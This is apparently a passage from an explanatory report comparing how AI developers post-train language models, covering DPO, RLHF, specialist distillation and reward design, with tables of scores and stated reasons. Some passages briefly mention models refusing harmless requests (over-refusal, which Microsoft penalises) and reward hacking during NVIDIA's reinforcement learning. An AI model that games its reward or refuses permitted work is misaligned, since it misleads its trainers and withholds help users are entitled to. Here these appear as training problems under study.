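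Recipes have varied since then. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA distil specialist models into one. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) with SFT on text, then joint reinforcement learning on text and images. Z.ai trained GLM-5 (February 2026) with separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour, and used distillation across the stages. Lambert and Timbers list no DPO stage for either model. But Lambert warns that each company decides how to present its work, so the real recipes may be more alike than they appear in the papers.

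Some developers have also dropped the KL penalty. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, notes that the report on Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, never mentions KL in its reinforcement learning objective, and calls "quiet omission" the default at the frontier. Mistral removed the penalty for Magistral in June 2025 because the policy moved far from the reference model anyway, and it judged the compute for keeping a reference copy unjustified. Lambert explains the change by arguing that a checkable answer is less open to over-optimisation than a learned reward. He adds that in Tülu 3, models learned mathematics from checkable answers without getting worse at other things. That argument is weaker for tone and refusals, which usually depend on a learned judge.

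Amazon's 2024 technical report on its first Nova models names SFT, reward models, DPO and PPO, but doesn't explain why the company used both DPO and PPO.

### NVIDIA's preference stage

NVIDIA kept a separate stage for training on human preferences after this had become less common. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Earlier NVIDIA models had separate stages for different tasks, but according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), training on all the tasks together was "more stable, less prone to reward hacking" and better overall.

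*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) extends this to 21 environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of scoring. Training on a single environment caused severe losses on other benchmarks. NVIDIA still gave software engineering its own stage, because those attempts took much longer and would have held up the rest. RLHF came last and was meant to improve instruction-following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". It also gave NVIDIA a means of control. The reward model was a language model that judged responses by written principles, and NVIDIA used these principles to guide behaviour on subjects such as safety and the model's identity.

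Timbers says NVIDIA saw "pretty massive gains" from RLHF. The description of the stage doesn't include before-and-after scores, so readers can't check this. Even such a comparison would miss part of the preference judge's effect, because NVIDIA had also used the judge during the first stage of reinforcement learning. The finished model scored 73.9 on Arena-Hard v2, a chat test, compared with 75.2 for Qwen3.5-122B and 90.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

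By October 2026, NVIDIA had moved its preference training into one reinforcement learning stage that mixed checkable rewards with preference rewards (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). For the Super model, NVIDIA then trained specialists, including an alignment teacher that learned mainly through RLHF. A judge compared each of this teacher's responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and NVIDIA averaged the scores for separate criteria instead of using one overall score.

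NVIDIA distilled these specialists in two stages because some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second, which focused on chat and vision. Another model from the same month was built to run on local machines, and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes training it with RLHF and several stages of reinforcement learning on agent tasks. NVIDIA has kept preference training in all of these recipes but changed where it occurs.

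### Microsoft's conservative recipe

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists "simplicity is sustainable" among its design principles. The company trained three specialist models with GRPO: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It says it split the training this way "to enable parallel development". Microsoft then fine-tuned one model on the specialists' responses and ran a light reinforcement learning stage to improve safety and style and reduce over-refusal.

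Lambert called this a conservative recipe. Timbers agreed and thinks it was a good choice for a new team, because he has often seen recipes fail after too many changes at once. Lambert expects Microsoft to try narrower specialists next. The recipe is simple only by the standards of large companies, since its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 GPUs.

Microsoft gives control as the main reason for its reward design. A reward model learns from human preferences, and programs check whether responses follow exact instructions. Microsoft also uses prompted AI judges. It calls them "a fast lever to shape the behavior of the model" because changing a judge's instructions doesn't require new labels or a new reward model.

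Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes a single reward that treats both unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects. The safety data label each prompt as one to refuse, partly refuse or answer, and a judge penalises responses that are more or less permissive than the label. A harmless question about common painkillers would be labelled as one to answer, so refusing it would lose reward. A response that breaks the safety policy gets the minimum reward, whatever its other merits.

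In support of this gate, Microsoft AI cites an audit in which 87.8% of the responses that broke the policy still scored at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. Averaging that score with a safety score could therefore have given an unsafe response a positive reward. For some other prompts, a less important reward counts only when every response in the group ties on the more important one. The engineers then don't have to put the two rewards on a common scale, but they also can't accept a small loss on the more important reward for a large gain on the other.

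In the data for combining the specialists, helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because reasoning responses are so much longer. Microsoft says this imbalance did no harm in practice, as long as it balanced the mixture by number of examples. It had to keep some science and coding problems in the final stage, because reasoning slowly got worse without them.

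Microsoft AI also refused to train on the outputs of other companies' models. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* gives the reasons as "quality, provenance, and control", and argues that developers can't fully understand a model's behaviour unless they can account for what shaped it. Control here means more than the ability to adjust a reward, and Microsoft doesn't test whether training on such outputs makes models harder to steer.

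Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* says of the company's methods, "we ablate, we measure, we document". The report gives numerical comparisons for the network's architecture, but it often gives no numbers for its post-training findings, such as the claim that style judges with three levels work better than those with finer scales. It also describes combining the specialist models without comparing the result with a single run on all the objectives.

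### A small team with a DPO stage

*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter mathematics model built at Paradigma. The team first distilled 5.5 million solutions from a three-billion-parameter model. They then ran DPO for only 140 updates of 128 pairs each, followed by three reinforcement learning runs, with short SFT stages between the second and third. The DPO pairs came from a dataset that Ai2 had published for Olmo 3, so the team didn't need to sample or label responses for that stage.

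The table shows the percentage of problems solved after each of the first three stages.

| Test | Distillation | DPO | First reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| AIME 2026 | 81.7 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 70.4 | 76.2 | 80.7 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 73.0 |
| Apex Shortlist | 23.3 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
| BeyondAIME | 57.2 | 52.3 | 65.3 |
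| ArXivMath May 2026 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 25.1 |

DPO raised three scores and lowered four, and the average fell by 0.3 points. Part of the fall may come from longer responses. On ArXivMath, the average length rose from about 41,000 tokens to 65,000 when the limit was 127,000. The scores in the table come from tests with a limit of 61,440, so many responses were probably cut off. The first reinforcement learning run shortened the responses and raised the average score by 8.4 points. These figures can't show whether that run would have done as well without DPO.

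For the first two reinforcement learning runs, the team used the simpler group average, as in GRPO, because training a value model takes extra computation. For the third, it trained a value model to give more credit to the steps that decide whether a long solution succeeds. Prignano and colleagues attribute the gains in that run to the value model together with a better starting point.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

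OpenAI reports using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with weighted rewards, and training on written safety rules in its accounts of GPT-4o's sycophancy and of deliberative alignment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI, and the training of selected character traits. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses.

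Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) lists SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as training methods, and says that Google increased the compute for reinforcement learning. The rewards came from checkable answers and from models acting as judges.

None of these documents names the company's preference-training algorithm or compares such algorithms. A developer could use ranked responses, for example, either to train a reward model or as preference pairs for DPO. Claims that frontier developers no longer use DPO therefore apply only to those that publish their training methods.

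### Customers who fine-tune through a provider

A business that rents a model can use only the training methods its provider sells. During 2025, OpenAI offered SFT, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning for selected models. With DPO, customers supplied preference pairs and could set β. With reinforcement fine-tuning, they supplied prompts and a grader. They could also combine several graders with a formula, which let them weight over-refusal separately. OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training on o4-mini, plus the usual price for any OpenAI model used as a grader. Amazon offered SFT, DPO and PPO for its Nova models.

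These services may not last. Timbers said in June 2026 that he thought OpenAI had shut down reinforcement fine-tuning and might be closing the rest of its fine-tuning services, but added that he could be wrong. He also thought that no company selling fine-tuning as a service had been very successful.

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more freedom by letting them write their own training loop for an open-weight model, using any of the methods above. The company runs the training on its GPUs and supports only LoRA. Lambert believes Tinker makes "some real amount of money", and notes that customers can own the weights they train. Timbers recommends such services to academics and new laboratories, because renting thousands of GPUs is very expensive for anyone who can't keep them in use.

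The price of a single training run is a small part of the cost of a serious project. At $2 per GPU-hour, the DPO run that He and colleagues did on a seven-billion-parameter model would cost about $37. Lambert advises companies to assume that any meaningful training effort will cost "at least millions or tens of millions".

### Which explanation fits the choices?

Compute is a better explanation for why small teams use DPO than for why large companies dropped it. A DPO stage uses little compute compared with months of reinforcement learning, so leaving it out saves almost none. Companies that distil several specialist models also don't choose the method that uses the least compute. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares three ways of combining skills learned from checkable rewards. Merging took almost no compute once the specialists existed, and mixed reinforcement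 learning needed no specialists. Distillation from several teachers converged fastest but used the most compute overall.

Developers' move to reinforcement learning for reasoning and agent tasks is consistent with the differences in quality, as R1-Zero and Limite both made large gains on these tasks. These differences don't settle whether DPO should come before reinforcement learning. Ai2 found DPO useful, Meta says too much of it restricts later training, and Limite's scores were mixed.

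Organisational capacity is the most directly supported reason for training specialists, since Microsoft states it outright. Developing the teachers and the student in parallel also created a technical problem for NVIDIA. According to a passage from its Nemotron 3 Ultra report that Lambert reads out on the podcast, simple distillation worked poorly when the teachers came from substantially different training pipelines. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA started most of the teachers from the same checkpoint as the student. But capacity can't explain everything, because *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes two models from one organisation, and only Super went through distillation.

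Lambert's own explanation for the decline of DPO is that it helps more when a model learns from the outputs of stronger models. Olmo 3 learned from the outputs of Qwen and DeepSeek models, which differ a lot from what its base model would write. He thinks that SFT on such data leaves rough edges, and that DPO smooths them. A company that makes SFT data from its own models has fewer rough edges to smooth, so it gains less from DPO. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that data from other models matters less to a model's final performance as the role of reinforcement learning grows.

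Olmo 3 and Limite fit this account because both learned from other developers' models and used DPO. Microsoft also fits, since it used neither DPO nor data from other developers' models. NVIDIA fits less well because its SFT data for Nemotron 3.5 Super include solutions from Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, yet it used RLHF instead of DPO. The account may therefore explain why developers want preference training, but not which kind they choose. Even that explanation is incomplete, because Microsoft trains on preferences without having any data from other developers' models to clean up.

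Timbers suspects that fashion explains some of the changes better than rigorous tests do. He points out that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, but in opposite directions. Their developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, each recommended the order they had used. Either the order matters less than they believed, or the best order depends on the rest of the training method. Fashion is hard to prove, though, because a company may have run careful comparisons and kept them private.

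### Choices, reasons and evidence

| Developer and model | Date | Method | Stated reason | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | July 2023 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Saves time and money compared with written examples | Scores for successive versions |
| Meta, Llama 3 | July 2024 | Rejection sampling, SFT and DPO in six rounds | Less compute than PPO and better instruction-following | No PPO scores or compute figures |
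| Ai2, Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | DPO matched PPO at lower cost | Comparison with lightly tuned PPO |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 2025 | Light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO | Too much SFT and DPO restricts exploration | No comparison |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | November 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | DPO adds what more SFT can't; limited capacity, according to Lambert | SFT and DPO compared on the same data |
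| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Super | Early 2026 | Reinforcement learning on 21 environments, then on software tasks, then RLHF | Fewer losses on other tasks; better interaction | No scores from before and after RLHF |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Three specialists, SFT, light reinforcement learning | Simplicity and parallel development | Audit in support of the safety gate; no comparison with a single run |
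| Paradigma, Limite 1B | September 2026 | Distillation, DPO, reinforcement learning with short SFT stages | Efficient use of data; no separate reason for DPO | Scores after each stage |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | Joint reinforcement learning, specialists, two-stage distillation | Benchmarks improve and decline at different rates | Stated as an observation |
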